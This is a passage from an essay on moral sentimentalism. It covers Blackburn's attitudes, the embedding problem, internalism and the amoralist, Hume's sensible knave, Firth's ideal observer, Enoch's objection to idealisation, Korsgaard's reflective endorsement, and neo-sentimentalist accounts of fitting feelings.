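But people also express dislikes that aren't moral, and try to get others to share them. Simon Blackburn distinguishes moral attitudes by the further attitudes that accompany them. At the lowest level, a person simply dislikes sponging. At higher levels, she also wants other people to dislike it, is against those who don't, and may even be against people who tolerate them. Blackburn also suggests that we want to keep our moral attitudes and would resist losing them. Alexander Miller objects that someone who finds Wagner's music ugly may be glad that he does and resist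 any attempt to change his taste. He could presumably look down on people who enjoy it, and on their friends. Blackburn might answer that the man is being moralistic about music, but then we need some other way to tell moralising from snobbery. Kauppinen thinks the difference is that moral attitudes typically arise from an impartial attempt to share the reactions of the people affected.

### The embedding problem

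Non-cognitivists also have trouble with sentences in which a moral word doesn't express anybody's approval or disapproval. Peter Geach raised the problem in the 1960s, crediting the basic point to Gottlob Frege. The following short argument illustrates the problem.

1. If sponging is wrong, then getting your wife to sponge is wrong.
2. Sponging is wrong.
3. Therefore getting your wife to sponge is wrong.

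The argument is clearly valid. But someone can accept the conditional sentence in line 1 while having nothing against sponging, so "sponging is wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. If it expresses disapproval in line 2, and that is all it means, its meaning has changed between the lines. The argument would then fail for the same reason as "if the bank is muddy, we'll need boots; the bank has my savings; so we'll need boots". The view that moral judgements are beliefs avoids this problem, because the words can express the same proposition whether or not the speaker asserts it.

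Blackburn once suggested that the conditional expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. Someone who accepts it is against disapproving of sponging without also disapproving of getting other people to sponge. If she accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion, she would have exactly the combination she is against. This explains what is wrong with her position, but it seems to be the wrong kind of fault, because a man who disapproves of smoking and smokes also has a combination he is against, and he hasn't contradicted himself. Later non-cognitivists have offered more complicated answers. Needing a special theory of "if" is a real disadvantage, since other subjects don't require one, but it affects only some sentimentalists. Those who think moral judgements are beliefs about feelings can treat the argument like any other.

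### The amoralist and the depressed friend

The best evidence for internalism is that people's motives usually change along with their judgements. If a woman who pickets an abortion clinic is persuaded that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop picketing. The contemporary philosopher Michael Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by assuming she has a general desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He thinks a good person cares directly about justice or the welfare of her friends, and that caring only about rightness as such is "a fetish or moral vice".

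The charge of fetishism seems exaggerated. Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies that a desire to be moral can lead people to care about a new aim, which they then pursue for its own sake. A man may start visiting his aunt because he thinks he ought to, and within a year be going because he is worried about her. Externalists can also accept that a good person has desires other than the desire to be moral.

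Externalists' favourite counterexample is the amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong and is completely indifferent. Internalists reply that he doesn't really mean it. R. M. Hare said that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, as a criminal does when he tells the judge that he knows his act was "wrong" and means only that other people call it wrong. This is more plausible for the criminal, who wants a shorter sentence, than for a woman in another example from the encyclopedia. She has helped the sick and poor for twenty years because she thought she ought to, but then decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue. She still thinks she ought to help, and it is hard to believe that she now means something different by "ought".

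Depression is an even more ordinary counterexample. A depressed man may think he ought to ring a friend whose mother has died, yet feel no inclination to do it. It would be odd to tell him that he no longer thinks he ought to, particularly as the thought may be making him feel worse. An internalist could say that feeling worse shows some trace of motivation. That may be true of many depressed people, but we can't assume it of all of them unless we already accept internalism.

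Adina Roskies (2003) looked for amoralists among people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, low in the front of the brain. These patients reason about moral questions at a normal level, yet often fail to act on their judgements, and they don't show the usual change in skin conductance in response to emotional events. Roskies takes this as evidence that they have no motivation. That is a large step, since someone could have a weak motive without a change in skin conductance. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine also question whether the patients are making genuine moral judgements. The experiments on psychopaths don't settle the matter either.

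Most internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. Roskies objects that if "practically rational" just means wanting to do what you judge best, this claim becomes trivial. Other internalists say that a moral judgement need only be connected with judgements that did motivate, either the person's own earlier ones or those of her community. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found that laypeople's intuitions gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism.

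The conditions also weaken the argument for non-cognitivism. If moral judgements motivate only normal people, they could be beliefs that work together with desires normal people have. David Brink, an externalist, suggests that sympathy may be one source of such desires. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what they believe is right, but they could hold the belief without the desire. This view keeps the Humean psychology but gives up the strong premise Hume needed against the rationalists.

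### Can a belief produce a desire?

John McDowell rejects the argument's other premise, that a belief can't motivate without a separate desire. On his view, a virtuous person's understanding of a situation can be enough to move her. When she hears that a friend is in trouble, she doesn't first form a neutral belief and then consult her desires. Anyone who fully shared her understanding would also want to help, he argues, so someone who isn't moved doesn't fully share it.

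This fits how people often describe themselves. When asked why they resisted a temptation, they tend to say that giving in would have been wrong, without mentioning a desire. But people are unreliable about their own motives, so a Humean can discount these reports. McDowell's claim is also hard to test. The swindler who is good at imagining his victim's perspective seems to understand her situation very well. McDowell has to say that the swindler misses something, but it is difficult to say what without mentioning that he doesn't care.

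Michael Smith accepts that we never act without a desire, but he thinks a belief can give rise to one. On his view, to believe an act is right is to believe that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. The depressed man believes that if he were well informed and thinking clearly, he would want himself to ring his friend. If he doesn't want to ring, his desires don't fit this belief, and a rational person tends to remove such a mismatch by acquiring the desire. So moral judgements can be beliefs and still move everyone who is rational.

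Michael Smith's reply is better than McDowell's because it explains how someone can make a moral judgement and fail to act on it. Its weakness is its account of what the judgement means. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires, but Hume would see no reason why they should. A man who cares only about his finger might think carefully, learn every fact and still care only about his finger. If so, his belief about what he would want on reflection won't give him a desire to help anyone. Hume can accept that beliefs about what we would want on reflection sometimes change what we want, but deny that those beliefs are about morality.

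### Appearances that move us

*Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (Kauppinen, 2013) proposes that both sides are right, but about different states of mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Kauppinen thinks an act can likewise appear wrong to someone who doesn't believe it is. He holds that these moral appearances are emotions and that they motivate us by themselves. Moral beliefs, on his view, are ordinary beliefs that we use as premises in further reasoning, and they may not motivate us.

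*A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* gives an example from its author's life. He is fairly convinced that giving money to street beggars does them no good. But when he walks past one in the rain and sees the weathered face, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels drawn to do so. The paper explains Huckleberry Finn in the same way. Huck believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but doing so doesn't seem right to him, and he lies to protect Jim.

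On this account, judgement and motive usually go together because a single feeling produces both. Indignation at J.'s neighbour leads a reader to believe that he acted wrongly and to want to tell him so. She can keep the belief after the indignation has gone. Beliefs can also motivate in other ways. Much as Michael Smith says, someone who clearly grasps what "wrong" implies is irrational if her belief doesn't move her. Someone with a poor grasp of the word, perhaps picked up from other people, needs a separate desire to do whatever is right. An amoralist may have genuine moral beliefs that rest on this poor grasp, but lack both the desire and the feelings.

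Kauppinen's view accounts well for the depressed man, who has kept his belief but lost the appearance. But the feelings in Kauppinen's examples may not be moral appearances at all. Huck is fond of Jim, who has just called him his best friend, and fondness would explain the lie without any impression of what is right. Kauppinen could answer that a moral appearance is a feeling from a standpoint other people could share. But Huck lies on the spur of the moment, and it isn't clear that he has taken up such a standpoint.

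If Kauppinen is right, Hume's argument shows at most that moral appearances come from feeling, not that moral judgements do. A rationalist can accept this and say that reason corrects appearances, as a ruler corrects how the two lines look.

### Why should corrected approval move me?

Hume's argument also creates a problem for his own theory. On Sayre-McCord's reading, to judge a trait virtuous is to judge that it would win approval from the general point of view. That judgement is a belief about how people would feel in certain conditions. If beliefs can't motivate anyone, neither can this one, and Hume's objection to Clarke applies equally to Hume's own theory. The problem gets worse the more a sentimentalist idealises the spectator, because I may have very little in common with her.

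It is also not obvious how actual approval would move me. Hume treats it as a faint love for another person, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he says that love and pride don't directly cause action. I could admire J.'s generosity without doing anything generous myself. Hume's best explanation relies on our feelings about ourselves. He says in the *Treatise* that a man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and do the grateful thing from a sense of duty. Similarly, J.'s neighbour might buy him the diving course to stop feeling mean. This explains how approval can lead to action, but only in someone who is uncomfortable with his own meanness.

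Near the end of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume discusses a "sensible knave" who isn't uncomfortable about cheating. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but he cheats when he can do so safely. If he had borrowed money from a miser and learned that the miser had lost the only record of the loan and forgotten about it, he would keep the money. Hume can't tell him that the system of property depends on his repaying, because one secret default will do it no noticeable harm.

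Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that such a man would accept. If his heart doesn't rebel at the thought of cheating, he has lost an important motive to be honest. Hume still argues that knaves tend to become greedy and get caught, and that even those who escape give up peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves for what he calls "worthless toys and gewgaws".

The warning about getting caught is sensible, since people easily persuade themselves that a fraud is safe, but it only gives the knave a reason to cheat less often. The appeal to peace of mind is weaker. Honest people enjoy thinking about their own integrity because they already value honesty. The knave doesn't value it, so he has little of that enjoyment to lose. Money can also buy necessities, not just toys. If the debtor's children are hungry, he may reasonably think that keeping the money matters more than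 his self-respect.

Hume's answer works much better for an honest person who wonders whether she is foolish to be honest. She would feel wretched if she kept the money, so he can truthfully tell her that she isn't missing anything. This gives her a reason to stay honest but doesn't give the knave a reason to become honest.

Kant would say that, whatever the knave feels, he has a reason to repay the miser, because he depends on other people's honesty while making an exception for himself. This argument might not move the knave either, but it is meant to show that he is making a mistake, and people can be mistaken without caring. A Humean can reply with Bernard Williams's view that something is a reason for a person only if it could motivate him, given the desires and other attitudes he has now. On that view, the knave may have no reason to repay the miser. Most people would find this hard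 to accept, and would think that he owes the money whatever his temperament.

Hume can still say that the knave is vicious, since a man who cheats whenever it is safe is dangerous to everyone around him. In Hutcheson's terms, other people have justifying reasons to condemn him, but he has no exciting reason to change. He may agree that any impartial person would disapprove of him and still ask what makes their disapproval more than a fact about them.

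## From what is approved to what deserves approval

We can ask the knave's question about any kind of approval. Crowds once enjoyed public hangings and thought them right, but that doesn't prove the hangings were right. A sentimentalist who wants feelings to settle what is right has to connect being approved of with deserving approval, and the simplest way is to say that they are the same.

### "He behaved badly" as a report of feeling

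According to speaker subjectivism, someone who says that J.'s neighbour behaved badly means that she disapproves of what he did. Hume sometimes seems to hold this view. He writes in the *Treatise* that when you call an action vicious, "you mean nothing, but that from the constitution of your nature" you feel blame when you think about it. The view avoids the embedding problem because it makes moral judgements true or false in the ordinary way, and it explains why moral judgements are usually accompanied by some motivation.

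Thomas Reid, who succeeded Smith as professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, attacks this view in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He imagines a friend making two remarks, first that a man acted well and worthily, and then that the man's conduct gave the friend a very agreeable feeling. If approval is only a feeling, the two remarks should mean the same. Reid gives two reasons why they don't. The first remark is about the man, and only the second is about the speaker. One can also contradict the first without giving offence, because reasonable people accept differences of opinion, but contradicting the second means calling the friend a liar, since he must know what he felt.

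The point about grammar isn't decisive. "Zheng is tall" doesn't mention children, but it may mean that Zheng is tall for a child. Some philosophers, called contextualists, think "wrong" similarly means "wrong by a certain standard", which may be the speaker's own or one she shares with her listeners. Reid's point about contradiction is harder to answer, and G. E. Moore made it the basis of a famous objection in 1912.

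Suppose J.'s sister says, "He behaved badly," and the neighbour's wife replies, "No, he didn't." On the simplest subjectivist view, the sister's statement is true if she disapproves of what he did, and the wife's is true if she doesn't. Both statements can be true, so the women haven't contradicted each other. The wife could even say, "What you say is true, but he didn't behave badly." The view implies that they disagree no more than two people who give different answers when asked their names, but they obviously do disagree.

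Gilbert Harman replies that when we call something wrong, we presuppose that our listeners share our moral standards, and we can then disagree about what those standards imply. This would explain a quarrel between two people with similar values, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can also disagree with people outside the conversation. Other subjectivists say the two women disagree in attitude. If the sister wants the neighbour to suffer for what he did and the wife wants him left alone, they can't both get what they want.

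Two bidders at an auction are also in conflict, but neither thinks the other has made a mistake. Manne and Sobel discuss a related argument by David Enoch, a philosopher who believes in moral facts independent of our responses. Compromise seems fair when two friends prefer different restaurants, but not when they disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous. Enoch thinks moral disputes are more like disputes about facts. A subjectivist can answer that people also refuse to compromise over preferences they care about deeply, such as whom to marry. That answer explains why the sister won't back down, but not why she thinks the wife is mistaken.

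Andy Egan raises a further objection. If Ellen is a Presbyterian, her thought that stealing is wrong might, on a view of this kind, be the thought that stealing arouses disapproval in Presbyterians. A sociologist with no religion could think exactly the same thing without condemning anybody. Jamie Dreier is happy with this result, because the evaluation can lie in Ellen's identifying with Presbyterians rather than in her believing a special kind of fact. If so, Reid was at least right that reporting a feeling isn't enough for judging an act.

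Defining "right" by the community's approval instead of the speaker's doesn't help much. *Naturalistic Definitions of ‘Right’* describes evolutionary and sociological thinkers who at times defined it this way. On that definition, a reformer contradicts herself if she says that duelling is wrong even though everyone around her approves of it. Yet her neighbours would understand her, and some might come to agree.

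### If people approved of slavery

Subjectivists can give up the claim about meaning and say only that feelings determine which acts are wrong. They can't require that anyone actually disapprove, because then an undiscovered murder wouldn't be wrong. In a more careful version, an act is wrong for Mary if she would disapprove of it on learning about it.

Suppose that, after years of propaganda, Mary and everyone she knows come to approve of slavery. On this account, slavery has become right for them. C. D. Broad says, more convincingly, that people who change in this way have become worse.

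The account also makes moral error too rare. Mary can be mistaken about an act if she has the facts wrong, or if she misjudges how she would feel about it. A slaveholder with doubts could therefore resolve them by finding out how he really feels. If he found, after honest introspection, that slavery didn't trouble him at all, then on this account he could no longer be mistaken, though most people would think this is when he is most badly mistaken.

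Prinz accepts some of these consequences. His 2007 book, as quoted in the encyclopedia, defines an action as wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and right if some observer has a sentiment of approval. Taken literally, this makes almost everything both right and wrong, since almost everything has supporters and opponents. The encyclopedia mentions female genital cutting as an example. The definition does better if Prinz always adds "for that observer", as his account of moral judgement suggests, because he thinks such judgements are true or false only relative to a judge. But it then follows that slavery was right relative to slaveholders who sincerely approved of it.

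Prinz can still explain some errors. He defines a sentiment as a standing disposition to feel certain emotions, so a passing emotion may not reflect any sentiment. The hypnotised students who were suspicious of Dan had no settled objection to choosing interesting discussion topics, so on Prinz's account they were mistaken about him even by their own standards. Prinz can also condemn slaveholders, since slavery is wrong relative to him. But he can't say that they got something wrong that he has got right. Relativists may think this is just an honest description of our situation, but it is a large concession, because people who argued against slavery thought they were correcting a mistake, and so did many slaveholders who changed their minds.

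### Firth's ideal observer

Hume's general point of view and Smith's impartial spectator suggest a way to keep morality tied to feeling without making it depend on who happens to be judging. Roderick Firth developed this idea most fully in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951). He proposes, roughly, that to judge an act wrong is to believe that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under ideal conditions. The reaction is the kind of moral experience we normally treat as evidence for our moral judgements. Firth leaves open whether this experience is a feeling, so a rationalist could also accept his definition.

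Firth finds the observer's traits by looking at how we decide moral questions, and especially at why we dismiss some people's verdicts. The examples in the table apply his list to people judging J.'s neighbour.

| Trait of the ideal observer | Fault it excludes | Example of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all the non-moral facts | Ignorance | She hasn't heard that J. owed the neighbour a year's rent |
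| Can imagine everything vividly ("omnipercipient") | Lack of imagination | She can't picture a day on a roof without lunch |
| Impartial | Favouritism | The neighbour is her brother |
| Dispassionate | Distorting emotions | She envies the neighbour his house |
| Consistent | Double standards | She excused a friend who did the same thing last week |

In other respects the observer is a normal human being.

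This definition solves most of the problems with subjectivism. J.'s sister believes any ideal observer would disapprove of the neighbour, and his wife believes this is false, so they contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground. The slaveholder can be wrong however carefully he examines his feelings, because he may be wrong about how an impartial person would react. Firth can also answer Reid. When we call a mushroom poisonous, we are saying what it would do to people who ate it, but we are still making a statement about the mushroom. Similarly, a statement about how an observer would react to an act can be a statement about the act.

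Propaganda remains a difficulty, because the observer is "otherwise normal" and propaganda could make it normal to approve of slavery. Perhaps the observer's knowledge and impartiality would correct this. If not, Firth could adopt a suggestion the encyclopedia takes from David Wiggins and fix the observer's starting point as the feelings that are normal for human beings now. These include a strong wish not to live at the mercy of others. Later changes in people's feelings would then not affect whether slavery is wrong.

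Peter Railton objects to fixing the starting point this way, because what is good for people depends on what they are like. If our tongues changed, different things would be sweet to us. But he thinks cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it, since its victims would still hate the pain. This seems a better explanation than Wiggins's of why slavery would still be wrong after the propaganda, because it makes the slaves' suffering decisive and the spectators' present feelings less important.

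### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Critics ask a similar question about the ideal observer. If Firth describes her in moral terms, as just or virtuous, he needs moral truths that don't depend on her reactions, and his account is circular. If he describes her only in non-moral terms, it isn't clear why her reactions should decide anything. Russ Shafer-Landau worries that such an observer might approve of ethnic cleansing, which would make it right on this account.

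Shafer-Landau admits he can't prove that every such description would have bad results. Firth's best reply is that his observer would be very unlikely to approve of ethnic cleansing, because she knows that the killers' beliefs about their victims are false, has no tie to either side, and vividly imagines what it is like to be driven out of one's home. But she also vividly imagines the killers' triumph. She will side with the victims only if she cares more about their suffering than about the killers' satisfaction, and nothing in the table guarantees this. Being dispassionate might even prevent it. If Firth removes her sympathy along with her envy and anger, a Humean will expect her to have no moral reactions.

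Campbell (2018) adds benevolence, holding that moral value depends on how a properly informed, rational and benevolent spectator would respond. This needn't be circular, because we can define benevolence without moral terms, as wanting other people to be well off. But we can also describe a spectator who cares most about honour, or about obedience to parents. If we choose the benevolent one because benevolence is a virtue, we are relying on a moral judgement that we made without appealing to her response.

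A sentimentalist can answer that we arrive at the observer by starting with human beings, who already have some sympathy, and removing the faults we object to in one another, rather than by choosing from all possible observers. The resulting observer cares about suffering because we do. I think this is the best reply to the dilemma, since it makes her reactions much less arbitrary. It also makes morality depend on what human beings are like, which Hume would have accepted but Price would not.

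### Why obey an observer who doesn't exist?

Critics have used another of Moore's arguments, from 1903, against theories of this kind. Someone may accept that every informed and impartial person would disapprove of an act and still ask whether it is wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "such that they would disapprove", asking this would be like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Since it makes sense to ask whether the act is wrong, Moore's followers conclude that the two aren't the same.

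The usual reply to Moore's argument is that people could sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists discovered that it is. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Some truths about meaning are also hard to see. Moore's argument therefore doesn't refute Firth, even if it weakens his claim about what we believe when we judge an act wrong.

Wrongness is supposed to give everyone a reason not to do an act, whatever they want, and it still isn't obvious how a fact about an imaginary person's reactions could do this. Mark Johnston says that we don't yet commend something by stating that it would be valued under certain conditions. Richard Joyce imagines being told that drunken Vikings would mock an action. Most people wouldn't care, and that wouldn't be unreasonable.

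Firth's method gives him a good answer about the Vikings, because his observer has only the traits we already demand of a judge. If the neighbour complains that J.'s sister is biased, or doesn't know the whole story, he assumes that impartiality and knowledge make a verdict worth listening to. He can't then dismiss the verdict of someone who has both merely because it goes against him. This argument doesn't work on the sensible knave, because he makes no such complaints.

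### When ideal observers disagree

Richard Brandt pointed out in 1955 that two observers could satisfy Firth's conditions and still react differently. Suppose a woman tells the police that her brother has robbed a shop. One observer grew up among people who put family loyalty first, and another among people who put the law first. Neither knows the woman personally, and both know all the facts. The first may disapprove of what she did while the second approves. The act is then neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition, because ideal observers would not all approve of it or all disapprove of it.

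Disagreement among observers is tolerable if it happens only in hard cases, since many people suspect that some moral dilemmas have no correct answer, and a theory might reasonably allow for that. But if observers disagreed about slavery, slavery wouldn't be wrong, which is a much worse result. To prevent this, Firth has to rely on normal human feelings being similar enough. Taking people's present feelings as the fixed starting point doesn't solve the problem, because those feelings already differ.

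Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, allows different ideal perspectives in matters of taste. A book may excite a young woman and annoy an old man, even if both are experienced and unprejudiced critics, and each may be right relative to critics of the same kind. Kauppinen still expects plenty of agreement, and would recommend *Crime and Punishment* to people he knows little about. Treating moral judgements in the same way would bring back Moore's problem. If J.'s sister and the neighbour's wife are each talking about observers who started out as she did, both may be right again. In ethics, Kauppinen instead requires the agreement of any impartial spectator.

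It is also doubtful that anyone could have all the traits of Firth's ideal observer. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an objection that he and others had raised to the theory that a person's good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. To compare all her possible first kisses, she would need to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but after experiencing a few, she could no longer experience another as a first kiss. An observer who imagines everything vividly faces the same problem with any experience that depends on innocence. Firth can answer that the observer needs only enough imagination to settle the case in front of her, but it is hard to say how much is enough without knowing the right verdict.

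### Enoch and the watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks feelings determine what is right should prefer ideal feelings to actual ones. It makes sense to check the battery in my watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged battery makes its reading more accurate. But if my watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and I would have no such reason to check the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to inform the observer and remove her bias if she is trying to detect something that is already there. Enoch thinks that if her reactions make acts right or wrong, idealising them is only a device for getting the answers we want.

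Firth might say that he is describing our actual practice, since we do trust informed and impartial people more. Enoch replies that we trust them because we believe, perhaps without realising it, that they are better at detecting independent moral facts. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about morality and keep only the parts they can defend. This exception is fairly large because, as Sobel notes, many supporters of idealised theories have proposed such revisions.

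Sobel also offers his own justification for appealing to informed desires in theories of what is good for a person. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between samples and taste them in different orders. We needn't know the answer in advance, or think that one flavour is best independently of her liking it. We only want her to respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. Similarly, if I want to marry somebody because I have a false idea of her, then in a sense I don't want to marry the person she actually is. Informed desires have more authority because they are desires for the thing as it really is.

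Sobel also denies that subjectivists must start from actual desires. Enoch thinks they must, because subjectivists want a person's good to suit her as she is and not feel alien to her. But a visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't feel alienated by their advice, even if she has never wanted the dish they recommend. Enoch defended his objection again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's argument seems right, but Kauppinen points out that it doesn't extend to morality. It explains why a judge should know what her options are like, but it gives her no reason to be impartial. J.'s neighbour could know exactly how hungry J. was and still care only about his own lunch, and his desire would still be for that lunch as it really was.

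Kauppinen answers Enoch with Hume's practical reason for correcting our feelings. If people act on whatever attitudes they happen to have, they run into trouble by their own standards, such as ill health, a broken marriage or garish wallpaper. Acting on uncorrected moral attitudes brings them into conflict with people who have other interests and loyalties. On Kauppinen's account, an ideal perspective is the one that most reliably avoids such problems. For moral attitudes, this is roughly the perspective of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator, because people who defer to her can get along whatever their particular aims. We therefore have a reason to correct our feelings even if there are no independent moral facts to detect. To use Enoch's comparison, people who want to meet for lunch have a reason to set their watches alike even if there is no true time.

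This is a good answer to the charge that idealising is pointless, but it supports a less idealised observer than Firth's. People who want to stop quarrelling need a standpoint they can take up, and nobody can take up the standpoint of someone who knows everything. Agreement would be easier to reach from Hume's general point of view, which requires far less knowledge. Kauppinen's answer also has the same problem with outsiders as Hume's appeal to convenience, since a group that expects to stay in power may find an unfair standard reliable enough for its own purposes. Enoch could fairly say that we object to such a group because its victims count, not because we expect trouble from them.

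### A moral sense that approves of itself

The contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard finds a different justification in Hume. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that he tests our mental powers by turning them on themselves. Reason fails this test in Book 1 of the *Treatise*. Any judgement may be mistaken, and so may our estimate of how likely the mistake is, and Hume thinks that if we kept correcting for this, we would end up believing nothing. But near the end of the *Treatise*, he says that the moral sense gains new force when, "reflecting on itself, it approves of those principles, from whence it is deriv'd". We learn that moral approval comes from sympathy with other people, consider sympathy from the general point of view, and find that we approve of it. On Korsgaard's reading, this reflective endorsement gives moral judgements their authority for Hume, without needing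 support from any fact outside human nature.

Hutcheson couldn't have used this test, because he thought it made no sense to call the moral sense good or evil, but Hume can, because he regards a person's capacity for sympathy as a trait that affects those around her. Our moral feelings might fail the test. Mandeville, for example, claimed that rulers had taught people to value virtue by flattering their pride. Someone who came to believe this could well feel differently about her own sense of honour, and might trust it less.

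But passing the test doesn't seem to be enough. If creatures who are pleased by cruelty learned that their approval came from a delight in suffering, they would presumably approve of that too. Hume could say that such creatures would soon have no society left, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that their approval failed its own test. Reflective endorsement can reassure people who already have decent feelings, much as Hume's reply to the knave reassures honest people, but it doesn't show that their feelings are better than the alternatives.

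Korsgaard's own objection uses the example of a lawyer whose dead client left a fortune to medical research. Going through the client's papers, the lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could destroy it without anyone knowing. The thought fills her with disapproval, but she has learned from Hume that people disapprove of such acts because they are usually harmful, and this one would do a great deal of good. She may then find it hard to go on endorsing her disapproval in this case, even if she thinks it good that people generally have it. Korsgaard concludes that we need to ask whether we can endorse each motive as we are about to act on it, and she thinks this leads to Kant's question of whether we can will our maxim as a law.

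A Humean can reply that the lawyer should consider what kind of person she would become. People rely on lawyers not to weigh the benefits of destroying a will, and from the general point of view we approve of a character that finds the idea repugnant. She may then feel better about her disapproval. But she can know all this and still see that one secret exception would do no harm, as the knave could.

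Part of the test belongs to sentiment and part to reason. The lawyer's endorsement may be a feeling, as Hume thought, and if she had no feelings about wills, nephews or honest lawyers, she would have nothing to endorse. But she uses reason to trace her disapproval to its source and to notice that its usual ground is missing. She also assumes that a feeling loses some of its authority when she can't defend it on reflection. Hume could call this assumption another feeling, an unease at being inconsistent. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts for reasons has to make it. If Korsgaard is right, a lawyer who felt no unease would still have to decide whether her disapproval was a good reason to keep the will.

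## When a feeling is fitting

Korsgaard's lawyer already knows that she disapproves of destroying the will. She wants to know whether destroying it deserves her disapproval. Some contemporary sentimentalists think that every moral judgement answers a question of this kind. On their view, to judge an act wrong is to judge that a certain feeling, such as blame, is fitting towards whoever does it, which means that the person deserves it. The American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call this approach neo-sentimentalism. It covers other evaluations too. To think a trait shameful is to think that shame is a fitting response to it, and to think a joke funny is to think amusement fitting. For wrongness, the formula is:

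An act is wrong if and only if it is fitting to blame whoever does it.

This leaves more room for error than subjectivism did. Mary may come to approve of slavery after years of propaganda, but if slaveholders still deserve blame, slavery is still wrong. In *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, an interview with Scarantino (2016), D'Arms describes a teenager who has become convinced that nothing is wrong with being gay but still feels deeply ashamed of it because his family and society condemn it. When he says that being gay isn't shameful, he means that shame isn't fitting. A survey of people's feelings couldn't show whether he is right, and he can't be reporting his own feelings or his community's, since he feels ashamed and they condemn being gay.

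### Colours and values

John McDowell and David Wiggins start from a comparison with colour, which Hume had also made. A coat is blue because of how it looks to normal eyes in normal light, but the blueness still belongs to the coat. McDowell and Wiggins think being funny and being wrong are qualities of this sort.

The comparison with colour fails at one important point. A coat is blue if it looks blue in daylight to everyone with normal sight. But if a joke makes a roomful of normal people laugh, a critic can still sensibly say that it wasn't funny, because a funny joke has to merit amusement, not just cause it. McDowell and Wiggins therefore say that wrong acts are those that merit blame, whether or not anyone feels it. Philosophers call their view sensibility theory.

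Another difference, Kauppinen points out, is that McDowell and Wiggins think we can't say what amusement is without mentioning the funny. We can't identify it by laughter, because people also laugh when they are nervous or being tickled. So the funny is what merits amusement, and amusement is the response that funny things merit. McDowell calls the two "siblings", because neither comes before the other.

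McDowell argues that wrong acts have nothing in common except the response they merit. If he is right, we can't leave out feelings and define wrong acts as, say, those that cause more unhappiness than some alternative. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that nobody could then learn the word "wrong" from examples, because there would be no pattern to pick up. McDowell could say that children learn the pattern by learning how to feel, much as they acquire a sense of humour without memorising a list of funny things. Jackson and his colleagues seem right that a sense of humour must respond to something in the jokes. But if nobody could describe that something without mentioning amusement, McDowell could keep most of his view.

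### Gibbard's norms for guilt and anger

Allan Gibbard explains fittingness in terms of the norms (rules about what to do or feel) that people accept, rather than as a quality of anything. In his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, he holds roughly that to call an act wrong is to accept norms that make it rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. In later work he describes moral judgements as plans for what to feel in various situations. On this view, a reader who condemns J.'s neighbour plans, in effect, to feel guilty if she herself ever treats a helper like that.

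Gibbard is a non-cognitivist, since accepting a norm isn't believing that something is the case. But he avoids the most obvious objection to Ayer because he allows a person's norms and feelings to differ. A tired reader can accept a norm that calls for anger at the neighbour without feeling angry, and the teenager can accept a norm against his shame while he is still ashamed. Gibbard can also say that a contented slaveholder is mistaken, but in saying so he expresses his own norms, and the slaveholder can call Gibbard mistaken in the same way.

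The embedding problem remains, because someone can say "if sponging is wrong" without accepting any norm about sponging. Gibbard also has to say what guilt is. If guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong, he has used the idea of wrongness to explain itself. If it is only an unpleasant feeling about something one did, it is hard to tell from embarrassment. The urge to make amends may not distinguish guilt either, since a host who burns the dinner may also want to make it up to her guests. Kauppinen finds D'Arms and Jacobson's challenge to Gibbard persuasive, and thinks expressivists in general have struggled to identify moral attitudes without arguing in a circle.

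### The demon who wants admiration

Many philosophers explain "fitting" by saying that there is sufficient reason for the feeling. Suppose an evil demon threatens to harm you unless you admire it. You have an excellent reason to admire it, but it isn't admirable. Likewise, if the demon threatens to harm you unless you blame J. for fitting the skylight, you have a strong reason to blame him, even though he has done nothing wrong. Philosophers say that such threats provide the wrong kind of reason. Gibbard has to deal with such reasons too, since people might sensibly accept a norm of admiring dangerous demons if it kept them alive.

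One reply is that the threat gives you a reason to make yourself admire the demon, perhaps by hypnosis, but no reason to admire it. This is plausible because hardly anyone can admire something on command. The reply is less helpful when people disagree about which considerations count. Someone who thinks a sexist joke's cruelty keeps it from being funny isn't responding to a threat, and we still need to know whether cruelty has any bearing on whether a joke is funny.

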